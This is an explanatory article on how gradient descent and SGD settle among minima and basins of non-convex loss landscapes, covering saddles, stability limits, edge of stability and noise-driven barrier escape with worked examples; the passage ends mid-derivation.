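# How gradient descent selects among local minima and basins in non-convex loss landscapes

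## Loss surfaces, basins and noisy gradient steps

Almost all developers train neural networks with gradient descent. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the network's outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples, and a number called the loss measures how far off the outputs are. Gradient descent starts with random parameters, computes which small change would lower the loss fastest, makes that change and repeats.

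For most networks, the loss has many low points, and two training runs that differ only in their random start or the order of the examples can end at different ones. This matters because two parameter settings can fit the training examples equally well and still give different answers on new inputs.

### The surface and its features

Write θ for the full list of parameters and ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example i. The training loss is the average over all N examples:

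L(θ) = (1/N) · [ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓ_N(θ)]

The loss landscape is the loss function viewed as a surface over all settings of the parameters. With two parameters, it would look like ordinary terrain, with the loss as the height. Older methods such as linear regression have a convex loss, shaped like a bowl, in which every downhill path leads to the lowest level. Deep networks have a non-convex loss, which Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) attribute in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* to the way a network stacks one layer of operations on another.

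The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient flow is the idealised process that moves continuously and exactly downhill:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Gradient descent stops only at critical points, where the gradient is zero. A critical point is a local minimum if no nearby point has a lower loss, and a global minimum if no point anywhere does. It is a saddle if the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, as at a mountain pass.

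The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, distinguishes these cases. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the surface along a set of perpendicular directions. They are all positive at the bottom of a simple bowl and have mixed signs at a saddle. Researchers summarize the curvature at a point with a single number called sharpness, using either the largest eigenvalue or the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. One point can be sharper than another by the first measure but less sharp by the second. Most measurements of the largest eigenvalue come from networks of around 10 million parameters, according to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026), so less is known about the largest models.

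*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) describes a persistent pattern in trained networks, in which a large bulk of the Hessian's eigenvalues lies near zero and a few are isolated outliers. The loss surface around a trained network is therefore nearly flat in most directions and steep in a few. A valley is a connected region of low loss that is steep across and nearly flat along its floor.

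A basin is the set of starting points from which gradient flow leads to the same minimum, or to the same connected set of minima. *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-parameter test function with three minima and two saddles, which splits the plane into three basins. The borders between them are the points from which gradient flow leads to a saddle. The barrier between two basins is the rise in loss along the path between them that climbs least, and the highest point of that path is usually a saddle.

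### A surface with two minima

A function of one variable is enough to show most of this:

f(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + x/10

Its slope is x³ − x + 0.1, which is zero at three points. The second derivative, 3x² − 1, gives the curvature.

| Critical point | x | f(x) | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep minimum | −1.047 | −0.352 | 2.29 |
| Barrier top | 0.101 | 0.005 | −0.97 |
| Shallow minimum | 0.946 | −0.153 | 1.68 |

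Starting points to the left of 0.101 lie in the basin of the deep minimum, and those to the right lie in the basin of the shallow one. A run must climb 0.158 to leave the shallow minimum and 0.357 to leave the deep one. The deep minimum is also sharper. Later sections use this function for calculations. Unlike the loss of a real network, it has no saddles, because it has only one variable, and its minima are isolated points with no valley floor to move along.

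### Noisy steps

A computer can't follow gradient flow exactly, so it takes separate steps. Gradient descent updates the parameters by

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η∇L(θ(k))

where the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Computing ∇L means going through all N examples for every step, which is too expensive for large datasets. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random batch of B examples instead and uses the average of their gradients. Gradient noise is the difference between this batch gradient and the gradient on all the data. It averages out to zero over many draws, but it pushes each single step off course.

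The size of the noise depends on how much the gradients of individual examples differ. *Deep Learning, Stochastic Gradient Descent and Diffusion Maps* (Fjellström and Nyström, 2022) gives the exact covariance of the noise for a batch of B examples from a dataset of N as the covariance of the single-example gradients multiplied by (N − B)/(B(N − 1)). This factor is zero when the batch is the whole dataset and close to 1/B when the batch is much smaller, in which case making the batch four times as large halves the typical size of the noise. The learning rate multiplies both the slope and the noise. Near a minimum, the noise is also much stronger in some directions than in others. Fjellström and Nyström approximate its covariance there as proportional to the Hessian, which makes the noise strongest in the directions where the surface curves most sharply.

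On the example function, noise in a single step can change which minimum the run reaches. At x = 0.15 the slope is −0.047, so a noiseless step with η = 0.1 moves the run right to 0.155, toward the shallow minimum. If the batch gradient is too large by 1, the step instead moves the run left to 0.055, past the top of the barrier, and from there the slope leads down to the deep minimum.

To study many such steps at once, theorists replace SGD with a continuous process. The idea is to run gradient flow and add Brownian motion, the random jitter of a particle in a fluid, at a strength that matches the gradient noise. Let σ² be the variance of the single-example gradients in some direction. One SGD step then adds a random displacement of typical size ησ/√B. If each step counts as a stretch of time η, Brownian motion adds a displacement of typical size √η per step, so it needs a factor of σ√(η/B)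 to match. The result is a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + σ√(η/B) dW

Here W is Brownian motion. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (Li, Tai and E, 2018) derives the general form, in which the strength of the noise can vary with direction and from point to point. In this equation the learning rate and the batch size appear only through their ratio η/B, so doubling both changes nothing as long as the equation describes SGD well.

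The noise has a visible consequence. With a constant learning rate a run does not come to rest at a minimum but keeps bouncing around it. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, computed how widely. They assumed Gaussian noise of constant strength, small steps, and a loss that is close to quadratic around the minimum. In a direction with curvature λ, the variance of the run's position then settles at

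ησ²/(2Bλ)

For the shallow minimum of the example function, with η = 0.1 and σ²/B = 1, this gives a typical distance of 0.17 from the bottom. The barrier top is 0.84 away, so a crossing requires an unusual run of noisy steps toward the barrier.

A lower learning rate should therefore let a run settle at a lower loss. Shi, Su and Jordan (2020), in *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators*, show this on an eight-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. The learning rate was 0.006 for the first 90 passes through the data, 0.003 for the next 120 and 0.0005 for the last 190. The training error levelled off at each rate, and did so at a lower value after each cut. This fits the formula, although the error curve alone cannot rule out that the run also moved to a different part of the landscape.

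Li, Tai and E proved that, over a fixed stretch of time, averages over many SDE runs differ from averages over many SGD runs by at most a constant times η. This guarantee does not cover single runs or waiting times that grow without limit as η shrinks, such as the time a run needs to cross a barrier. In *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) point out that the formal justification applies only to tiny learning rates, while the learning rates that work well in practice are not tiny.

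On the quadratic loss λx²/2, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is greater than 2, x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step, so the run diverges. Gradient flow misses this instability because it has no learning rate and converges to the minimum for any λ > 0. The SDE also has no instability at this threshold. This matters because networks typically train close to the threshold, as Schmid and Murray (2026) note in *Stochastic learning flow*.

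In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) calculated the SDE's error in the variance of SGD around a minimum. When the noise has the same strength everywhere, the true variance is 2/(2 − ηλ) times the variance from the SDE. It is about 5% larger at ηλ = 0.1, twice as large at ηλ = 1 and ten times as large at ηλ = 1.8. If the curvature also varies from batch to batch, the SDE's variance can settle while that of real SGD grows exponentially. Ignashin and colleagues also found, in vision and language models, that the variance along nearly flat directions keeps growing with the number of steps throughout training. The SDE is therefore a reasonable approximation in directions where ηλ is well below 1, but a poor one in the steepest directions of a network near the threshold.

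### Gibbs distributions and posteriors

Instead of following a run step by step, one can ask how likely it is to be in each place after a very long time. The simplest answer is a Gibbs distribution, which gives each point a probability density proportional to

exp(−L(θ)/T)

where T is the temperature. The name comes from physics, where the same formula describes a particle in contact with heat. At a low temperature nearly all the probability sits near the lowest points, and at a high temperature it spreads out. In the example function the density at the bottom of the deep minimum is about 7 times the density at the bottom of the shallow one when T = 0.1, and about 22,000 times when T = 0.02.

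Shi and colleagues show that the SDE converges to a Gibbs distribution if the noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point, and if the loss rises fast enough far from the origin. The temperature of this distribution is ησ²/(2B), which is why researchers often call η/B the temperature of SGD. In real networks, gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so this distribution is an idealisation.

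The posterior is a concept from statistics and does not depend on a training run. To compute it, one takes the prior, a distribution that states how plausible each parameter setting is before any data, multiplies it by the probability that each setting gives to the training data, and rescales the result to total 1. If the loss is the average negative log-probability of the examples, with the prior's share added as Mandt and colleagues do, the posterior is proportional to exp(−N·L(θ)), which is a Gibbs distribution with temperature 1/N. This temperature depends on the size of the dataset, while the temperature of SGD depends on the engineer's choice of η and B, so the two have no general reason to agree.

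### Many solutions with the same loss

In the example function, each minimum has a different loss, so a run's final loss shows which minimum it found. This isn't true for many neural networks, because they have more parameters than training examples. If a network outputs a single number, fitting N examples exactly imposes N equations on its P parameters, which leaves P − N directions free.

Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved this count for networks with smooth activation functions. After at most an arbitrarily small change to the data, the parameter settings with zero loss, if any exist, form a smooth surface of dimension P − N. Where the constraints are independent, the Hessian on this surface has N positive eigenvalues and P − N zeros, which fits the measured bulk of eigenvalues near zero. A network with k outputs has kN equations to satisfy,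 so the dimension becomes P − kN. A classifier with 10 million parameters, 50,000 training images and ten outputs could thus move in 9.5 million directions without changing its loss.

The proviso "if there are any" matters because Cooper's proof that zero-loss settings exist requires the last hidden layer to have at least as many units as there are examples, which is far wider than in most real networks. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) expects, but does not prove, that they exist at much smaller widths. The set of solutions is also not always continuous. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that a certain family of global minima is connected in networks wider than the task needs, but it also cites an example with a finite dataset and non-smooth activations in which researchers found isolated global minima.

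Large language models may not reach a minimum. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports large negative Hessian eigenvalues for a language model with 120 billion parameters, which suggests that the loss could still decrease in some directions. But the measurement used a public collection of Wikipedia text rather than the model's undisclosed training data, and the paper describes its plot as only indicative.

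When a continuum of solutions exists, different solutions along it can give different predictions on new inputs. For example, the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has zero loss on a single training example with inputs (1, 1) and target 1 whenever its weights add up to 1. Gradient flow from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and from (1, −1) it ends at (1.5, −0.5). On the new input (1, 0), the first solution gives 0.5 and the second gives 1.5.

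Sharpness can also vary between parameter settings that make the same predictions. For example, the model a·b·x, trained with squared error on the input 1 and target 1, has zero loss wherever ab = 1, and all these settings compute the same function. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at these settings is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 32 at (4, 0.25). SGD's behavior depends on the local curvature, so it can differ between these two settings.

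Four things besides the height of the loss can determine where a run ends. The starting point matters because gradient flow never leaves the basin in which it began. The learning rate also limits where a run can stay, because a step that is too long for the curvature of a minimum will move the run out of it. Noise can carry a run over a barrier, but the average wait (the escape time) grows steeply with the barrier's height, so the length of training matters too. If a run is long enough to move back and forth between basins, its position depends on how much probability each region holds, and a wide region can hold more than a deeper but narrower one.

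## How the starting point and the learning rate decide where descent can settle

Under gradient flow, a run ends at the minimum whose basin contains its start. In the running example, about 46% of starts drawn from a standard normal distribution fall to the right of the border at 0.101, and those runs end in the shallow minimum. This percentage depends only on the position of the border and the distribution of starts, not on the depths of the two minima.

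### Why random starts miss the saddles

A start exactly on the border between two basins leads to a saddle or, in one dimension, to the top of the barrier. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that this almost never happens from a random start. Their theorem covers strict saddles, which are critical points where the surface curves downward in at least one direction. One of their examples is the function

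g(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2

which has a saddle at (0, 0) and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − η and, while y is small, multiplies y by about 1 + η. So x shrinks while any nonzero y grows, and a run near the saddle can only converge to it if y is exactly 0. The starts with y = 0 form a line, which has no area, so a random start lands on it with probability zero.

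The general proof has the same structure. Close to a strict saddle, the points from which a run can converge to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so the surface has zero volume. Any run that converges to the saddle must enter this surface at some step. Lee and colleagues require η to be below 1/L, where L is an upper bound on the curvature everywhere, which makes each step a smooth and reversible map. Tracing a set of zero volume backward through such maps gives only sets of zero volume, so the starting points that lead to the saddle also have zero volume. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to saddles that form continuous sets, and to functions like g whose curvature has no upper bound.

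Pemantle (1990), in *Nonconvergence to Unstable Points in Urn Models and Stochastic Approximations*, had reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Pemantle proved that a process whose nth step is of order 1/n can't converge to an unstable point if the noise pushes in enough different directions. Because the noise prevents convergence, the conclusion holds even for a run that starts exactly at the saddle.

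These theorems don't bound how long descent can stay near a saddle. On g with η = 0.1, for example, a run that starts at y = 0.000001 needs roughly 140 steps before y reaches 0.5. The theorems also don't cover saddles with no negative curvature. The loss (abc − 1)²/2 has such a saddle at a = b = c = 0, where all second derivatives are zero even though the loss falls if all three parameters increase together.

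Avoiding saddles only gets a run to a local minimum. In some problems this is enough, because every local minimum is also global. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) describes several such problems. Networks with nonlinear units, however, can have bad local minima. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) constructs one for a network of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. At this minimum, every unit is off for at least half of the training examples, so small changes to the weights don't affect the loss on those examples. The network already classifies the remaining examples well enough that they produce no gradient either. The same paper gives an example in which SGD probably ends at a local minimum if the network is small enough, but at a global minimum if it is large enough.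 Network size can therefore affect the chance that a random start is a good one.

### A start that leads to a bad global minimum

The result of a training run can depend heavily on its starting weights, even when the run fits all its training data. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, showed this with four standard image-classification networks on several datasets. They made multiple copies of each training image, zeroed a random subset of the pixels in each copy, gave every copy a random label and trained the network until it had memorized these labels. Starting from the resulting weights, they then trained normally on the original images with the correct labels, and compared this with training the same networks from random weights.

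The table gives their results for ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case, so the results differ only in accuracy on new images.

| Training method | Test accuracy from random weights | Test accuracy from random-label weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
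| With random crops and flips of the images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With plain SGD, starting from weights trained on random labels instead of from random weights lowered test accuracy by almost 29 percentage points. For each run, Liu and colleagues divided the distance between the first and last weights by the size of the last weights. This ratio was about 0.95 from random weights and only 0.21 from the random-label weights. The second run therefore seems to have stopped at a solution close to where it began and kept much of the structure the network had built to memorize random labels, which may explain its lower accuracy.

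With all three additions, the ratio rose to 12.4. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the additions change the landscape and let SGD escape. But a ratio this large also means the starting weights were at least 11 times as large as the final ones, so much of the distance comes from weights shrinking toward zero.

The momentum result is harder to explain by a changed landscape, because momentum doesn't change the loss function. It adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. With the fraction of 0.9 that Liu and colleagues used, steps in a steady direction become ten times as long, so momentum may have worked here like a higher learning rate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a very high initial learning rate could also free plain SGD from a bad start. NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, noted in its meta-review that explicit regularization may trade off against the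 learning rate in networks with batch normalization, a common rescaling of each layer's signals. It also recommended weakening the claim that explicit regularization is stronger than SGD's implicit bias to "can be stronger".

The experiment shows that standard SGD can end in global minima with poor test accuracy, but not that ordinary training does so. Liu and colleagues had to construct the bad starting points deliberately, and they point out that runs from independent random weights tend to generalize about equally well.

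### The longest step a minimum can hold

With steps of finite length, being in the right basin is no longer enough. As on the quadratic loss earlier, each step near a minimum with curvature h multiplies the distance to it by 1 − ηh, so the minimum can hold gradient descent only if

η < 2/h

With many parameters, every eigenvector of the Hessian has its own factor, so the largest eigenvalue sets the limit.

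In the running example, the limit on the learning rate is 0.87 for the deep minimum and 1.19 for the shallow one, so at η = 1 gradient descent can settle only in the shallow minimum. A run that starts near the deep minimum moves away from it but doesn't reach the shallow one. It ends up jumping between −1.188 and −0.799, where the loss is still far lower than at the shallow minimum. The starting basin also no longer decides the result. A run that starts at 1.6, on the shallow side, lands at −0.996, on the deep side, after a single noiseless step.

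The limit is stricter for SGD because the curvature varies between examples. Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, derived this stricter limit for networks that fit every training example exactly. At such a minimum the gradient of each example's loss is zero, so SGD could stay there if nothing disturbed it. The limit concerns whether SGD returns to the minimum after a small push.

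Suppose that example i has curvature hᵢ at the minimum, with mean a and standard deviation s over all examples. In one dimension with B = 1, a step on example i multiplies the distance by 1 − ηhᵢ. Averaged over the examples, the squared distance changes by a factor of (1 − ηa)² + η²s². A larger batch averages the curvatures of its members, which reduces their variance by the same factor that applies to gradient noise. The condition for stability becomes

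(1 − ηa)² + η²s² · (N − B)/(B(N − 1)) ≤ 1

For a large dataset and a much smaller batch, this simplifies to

η ≤ 2a/(a² + s²/B)

If one example in ten has curvature 20 at a minimum and the others have none, the mean curvature is 2 and the standard deviation is 6. The largest stable learning rate is then 4/(4 + 36) = 0.1 for single examples and 4/(4 + 9) ≈ 0.31 for batches of four. Using the full dataset removes the sampling variation, so the limit rises to 2/2 = 1. At η = 0.5, gradient descent on the full dataset would settle at this minimum, while SGD with batches of four would leave it.

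Wu and colleagues give an example with two minima, at 0 and 1, that both have zero loss and a mean curvature of 2. At 0, the two training examples each have a curvature of 2, while at 1 their curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8. (The paper prints half these values, but its conclusion holds for the correct ones.) With η = 0.7, gradient descent is stable at both minima, but SGD that starts within 0.00001 of the minimum at 1 leaves it and converges to 0.

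This condition concerns the average squared distance, which a few extreme runs can dominate. Whether a typical run returns to the minimum depends on the average of ln|1 − ηh|, where h is now the curvature of the sampled batch. If this average is negative, the distance shrinks in the long run. In the case with one steep example in ten and B = 4, the average stays negative up to η ≈ 0.37. For η between 0.31 and 0.37, almost every run that is near the minimum converges even though the average squared distance grows without limit. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) argues that requiring this kind of long-run growth rate to be negative is the right way to extend the gradient descent rule to SGD, although its proof needs extra assumptions about the minimum.

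In many dimensions, SGD can be unstable at a minimum even when no single direction is sharp enough to make it unstable. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives a bound of 2/η on the trace of the Hessian at minima where SGD is stable, whatever the size of the model or the dataset. Gradient descent only needs the largest eigenvalue to stay below 2/η. It would be stable at a minimum with ten directions of curvature 1/η, but the trace there is 10/η, five times the limit for SGD.

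### How well the limits predict trained networks

Wu and colleagues tested the gradient descent limit on two small networks with squared error. One had about 900,000 parameters and learned 1,000 clothing images from FashionMNIST. The other had about 71,000 parameters and learned 1,000 images of airplanes and cars from CIFAR-10. They trained both networks with gradient descent at several learning rates until the loss fell below 0.0001, then measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

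| Learning rate | Limit 2/η | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

No result exceeds the limit, as the theory predicts, but the theory doesn't explain why all but one come close to it. Runs with higher learning rates reached flatter minima, so such minima existed, but the runs with lower rates ended at sharper ones.

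In another test, Wu and colleagues found a solution with gradient descent at η = 0.1, then continued from it with SGD at the same learning rate. The standard deviation of the curvature there (in many dimensions, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the variance matrix) was 45.2. Under a simplified form of their condition, SGD can stay at a solution only if this value is at most √B/η. That limit is 10 for B = 1 and 20 for B = 4, and SGD left the solution in both cases. On a version of the dataset with 200 extra randomly labelled images, the standard deviation was 51.7, and SGD stayed at the solution with B = 100, where the limit is about 100.

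The stability analysis treats the loss as quadratic around the minimum. This fails for the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, because its Hessian vanishes at the minimum, so Wu and colleagues used squared error. The stability limits only rule out minima, so when several are stable at a given learning rate and batch size, something else must determine which one a run reaches.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

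Wu and colleagues suggested that gradient descent ends at minima with sharpness near 2/η because sharp minima are far more numerous than flat ones. Later work pointed to a different explanation. Sharpness, measured as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, often rises during training, which researchers call progressive sharpening. It reaches about 2/η and then stays close to that value while the loss continues to fall over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues (2021) named this regime the edge of stability. In a review of this work, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026, *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*) point out that the same sharpening occurs under gradient flow, so finite steps and noise can't be its cause. They cite intervention experiments as evidence that it comes from slopes in the landscape that lead toward sharper regions.

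The quadratic approximation can't explain why a run remains at the threshold, because on a quadratic loss any run beyond it diverges. The running example shows what else is involved. At η = 1, the run near the deep minimum jumps by 0.194 to either side of −0.994. The slope at this midpoint is 0.11, which on its own would push the run left, back toward the minimum. But the curvature differs between the two sides, so the average slope over the two points isn't the slope at their midpoint m. For jumps of size δ to either side, it is

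f′(m) + (δ²/2) · f‴(m)

The third derivative f‴ measures how fast the curvature changes. The second term equals −0.11 here and cancels the first, so the oscillation itself pushes the run toward lower curvature. The curvature is 2.29 at the minimum and 1.96 at the midpoint, just below the threshold of 2.

In a network, progressive sharpening raises the curvature until the run begins to oscillate along the direction of highest curvature. The oscillation then pushes the parameters toward flatter regions, and the two effects balance when the curvature is near 2/η. Cohen, Damian and colleagues later proposed "central flows", which describe the average path of the run with a differential equation. The equation adds the push toward lower curvature to gradient flow, with the size of the oscillation set so that the largest eigenvalue does not exceed 2/η. It describes training on the full dataset,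 so it leaves out gradient noise.

The learning rate affects where a run goes long before it nears a minimum. Gradient flow would continue into sharper regions, while gradient descent at a finite learning rate turns away from them. Two runs from the same start but with different learning rates can therefore separate even without noise.

The noise in SGD also influences where it settles, but doesn't always lead it to flatter minima. Xu and colleagues solved a model in which SGD moves toward solutions with small gradient fluctuations, which can be flatter or sharper than the alternatives, depending on the noise in the labels.

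### Basin size and flatness

Flatness describes the curvature at the bottom of a basin, while the basin's size depends on where its borders lie. Patel (2018), in *The Impact of Local Geometry and Batch Size on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, uses this distinction to object to a popular explanation for why SGD finds flat minima, which is that noise makes a run wander and so spend more time in wide basins than in narrow ones. Patel argues that this explains a preference for large basins, not for flat minima. In Patel's one-dimensional example, the sharper minimum has the larger basin, so the popular explanation predicts that SGD will favor the sharper minimum.

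The running example has the same property. The deep minimum is sharper, so descent can settle there only with a smaller learning rate than the shallow minimum allows. But its basin is larger, containing 54% of starting points drawn from a standard normal distribution.

Patel's second objection is that random wandering is unlikely to explain why SGD leaves minima in high dimensions. Experimenters had found that SGD avoids minima where only a small fraction of the Hessian's eigenvalues are large, and noise of equal strength in every direction would rarely move SGD along the few corresponding directions. This objection is weaker if gradient noise is strongest in the steepest directions, as Fjellström and Nyström's approximation implies.

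Patel proposes instead that SGD, like gradient descent, leaves a sharp minimum because its steps are too long for the curvature. Patel extends the gradient descent limit to SGD by including the variation in curvature between batches. For a single parameter and a minimum that all examples share, the resulting condition is the same as Wu and colleagues' condition for a large dataset.

Patel calls this mechanism deterministic because the threshold depends only on the local geometry, the learning rate and the batch size. Unlike the wandering explanation, it predicts that there is a definite learning rate above which runs can't stay at a minimum, and that they move away from it exponentially fast. Patel reports that experiments on two non-convex problems confirmed both predictions. The mechanism doesn't apply at low learning rates, where every minimum is stable and a run needs noise to leave its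 basin.

### When SGD converges to a maximum

Variation in curvature can also have the opposite effect and hold a run at a point where the average loss curves downward. Ziyin, Li and colleagues proved this for a model with a single parameter w in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021). In one case, each example has a loss of either w²/2 or −w², with equal probability. The average loss, −w²/4, has a maximum at w = 0, and gradient descent moves away from it.

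SGD with η = 1 and B = 1, by contrast, multiplies w by 0 on the first kind of example and by 3 on the second. Once the first kind has appeared, w stays at zero. The probability that w is still nonzero after t steps is 2^(−t), so a run ends at the maximum with probability 1. The average of w over many runs nevertheless grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, because w has grown by a factor of 3^t in the few runs where it is still nonzero.

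As before, SGD converges to w = 0 when the average of ln|1 − ηh| is negative, whether this point is a minimum or a maximum of the average loss. In this case, the average is negative for learning rates between 0.5 and about 1.28. Below 0.5, SGD escapes the maximum. Ziyin and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs at η = 0.8 and saw them gather at the maximum. They then added w⁴/4 to the loss, which creates two minima at about ±0.71. No run converged to either, even though many started close to one.

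This doesn't contradict the theorems on saddles. Lee and colleagues considered gradient descent without noise. Pemantle assumed steps that shrink over time and noise that persists at the unstable point, whereas here the learning rate is constant and the noise disappears at w = 0. Ziyin and colleagues suggest that the origin of a deep network, where all weights are zero, could have this property too.

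Ziyin and colleagues also found the effect in a network with two weights, a squared activation function and contradictory labels for its only input. At η = 0.001, the runs reached the global minimum with a loss of 2.25. At η = 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at a saddle with a loss of 2.5, and above about 0.11 training diverged. They describe their examples as simplistic and far from practice. They note that large trained networks often have negative Hessian eigenvalues, but this could also mean that those networks were still descending when training stopped.

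## How sampling noise carries a run over a barrier

When the learning rate is low enough for every minimum to be stable, a run leaves its basin only if a rare series of noisy steps, most of them in the same direction, carries it to the top of the barrier. The escape time depends on how strong the noise is along this path.

### Kramers' formula

The physicist Hendrik Kramers published the standard formula for the escape time in 1940, for particles in contact with heat. It assumes Gaussian noise of the same strength in every direction and at every point. The temperature is then T = ησ²/(2B), where σ²/B is the variance of the noise in one batch gradient. One unit of time equals 1/η steps.

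*A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, 2020) gives the derivation. It considers many independent runs in the same well, where p(x) is the density of runs at x. The escape time is the share of runs in the well divided by J, the share that leaves per unit of time.

Escapes are rare, so the runs in the well have time to settle into a Gibbs distribution around its minimum a. The loss is nearly quadratic there, so the share of runs in the well is about p(a)·√(2πT/f″(a)).

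On the way out, the slope pushes runs downhill while noise spreads them from crowded places to emptier ones. The net flow is J = −f′(x)p(x) − T·p′(x), which is the same as

J · exp(f(x)/T) = −T · d/dx [exp(f(x)/T) · p(x)]

J has the same value all along the route, because runs don't pile up on the way, and p is close to zero on the far side of the barrier. Integrating from a to the far side therefore gives

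J · ∫ exp(f(x)/T) dx = T · exp(f(a)/T) · p(a)

Almost all of the integral comes from the neighborhood of the barrier top b, where it is about exp(f(b)/T)·√(2πT/|f″(b)|). Solving for J and dividing gives Kramers' formula:

escape time ≈ 2π/√(f″(a)·|f″(b)|) · exp((f(b) − f(a))/T)

For the running example, this gives the following escape times, in units of 1/η steps:

| Temperature | From the shallow minimum | From the deep minimum |
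|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 115 | 5,400 |
| 0.01 | 3.5 × 10⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |

A learning rate of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1 give a temperature of 0.05, so a run leaves the shallow minimum after about 1,150 steps. Making the batch five times as large lowers the temperature to 0.01 and raises the wait to about 350 million steps. The formula is most accurate when the barrier is many times the temperature. At a temperature of 0.05, the barrier around the shallow minimum is only about three times the temperature, so the estimate of 1,150 steps is rough.

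With many parameters, the exponent in the escape time stays the same, and the curvatures in all directions enter the factor multiplying the exponential. Sharpness therefore matters much less than barrier height when the noise is constant. In one dimension, making a minimum four times as sharp only halves the escape time. In the example, runs stay far longer in the deep minimum than in the shallow one, even though the deep one is sharper.

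### Why the noise follows the curvature

Gradient noise in a network isn't constant. Suppose the loss on example i is rᵢ²/2, where rᵢ is the network's error on that example, and let vᵢ be the gradient of the network's output. The gradient of the loss on the example is then rᵢvᵢ. Near a minimum these gradients nearly average out to zero, so for a batch much smaller than the dataset

noise covariance ≈ (1/B) · average of rᵢ²vᵢvᵢᵀ

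Hessian H ≈ average of vᵢvᵢᵀ

The exact Hessian has another term, which contributes little to its largest eigenvalues. Both matrices depend on the same vᵢ, so the curvature and the noise both tend to be large in directions where the outputs change strongly with the parameters.

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, add the assumption that the size of an example's error is unrelated to its vᵢ. One can then replace rᵢ² by its average, which is 2L:

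noise covariance ≈ (2L/B) · H

In this formula, the direction of the noise depends on the Hessian and its strength depends on the loss. Xie and colleagues instead use H/B, which they get from a statistical identity that holds when a model's predicted probabilities match the data. For squared error, the two formulas agree if the average squared error is 1. At a minimum that fits every example, H/B is wrong because the gradient noise is zero but the Hessian is not.

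The alignment also fails if the errors are concentrated on particular kinds of example. Suppose a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has inputs (1, 0) for half of the examples and (0, 1) for the other half. The targets are all 0 in the first half and evenly split between 1 and −1 in the second. At the minimum, w = (0, 0), the curvature is 1/2 in both directions, but all the noise is in w₂ because the first half has no errors.

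Mori and colleagues tested their assumption on a small network that sorted handwritten digits into even and odd. The exact matrix and its approximation had similar eigenvalues throughout training, except for the very smallest. This supports the predicted amounts of noise, but similar eigenvalues don't guarantee that the directions match. Xie and colleagues compared the two matrices more directly, entry by entry, on a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. They found a correlation of up to 0.999 among entries above a minimum size.

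The relationship between noise and loss varies with the loss function and the stage of training. In two networks trained with squared error, Mori and colleagues found that the noise variance was roughly proportional to the loss late in training, but not early on. With cross-entropy, the proportionality was less clear and held only in the middle of training. At low loss, the variance fell roughly as the square of the loss.

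### Escape when the noise grows with the loss

In one dimension, suppose the noise has variance c·h·f(x)/B, where h is the curvature at the minimum, f is now a positive loss, and c is a constant (2 in Mori and colleagues' formula). The temperature then changes along the climb:

T(x) = ηch·f(x)/(2B)

Under constant noise, the exponent in Kramers' formula is the height of the climb divided by the temperature. Here each small rise df adds df/T(x) to the exponent, and the total from the minimum a to the barrier top b is

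(2B/(ηch)) · ln(f(b)/f(a))

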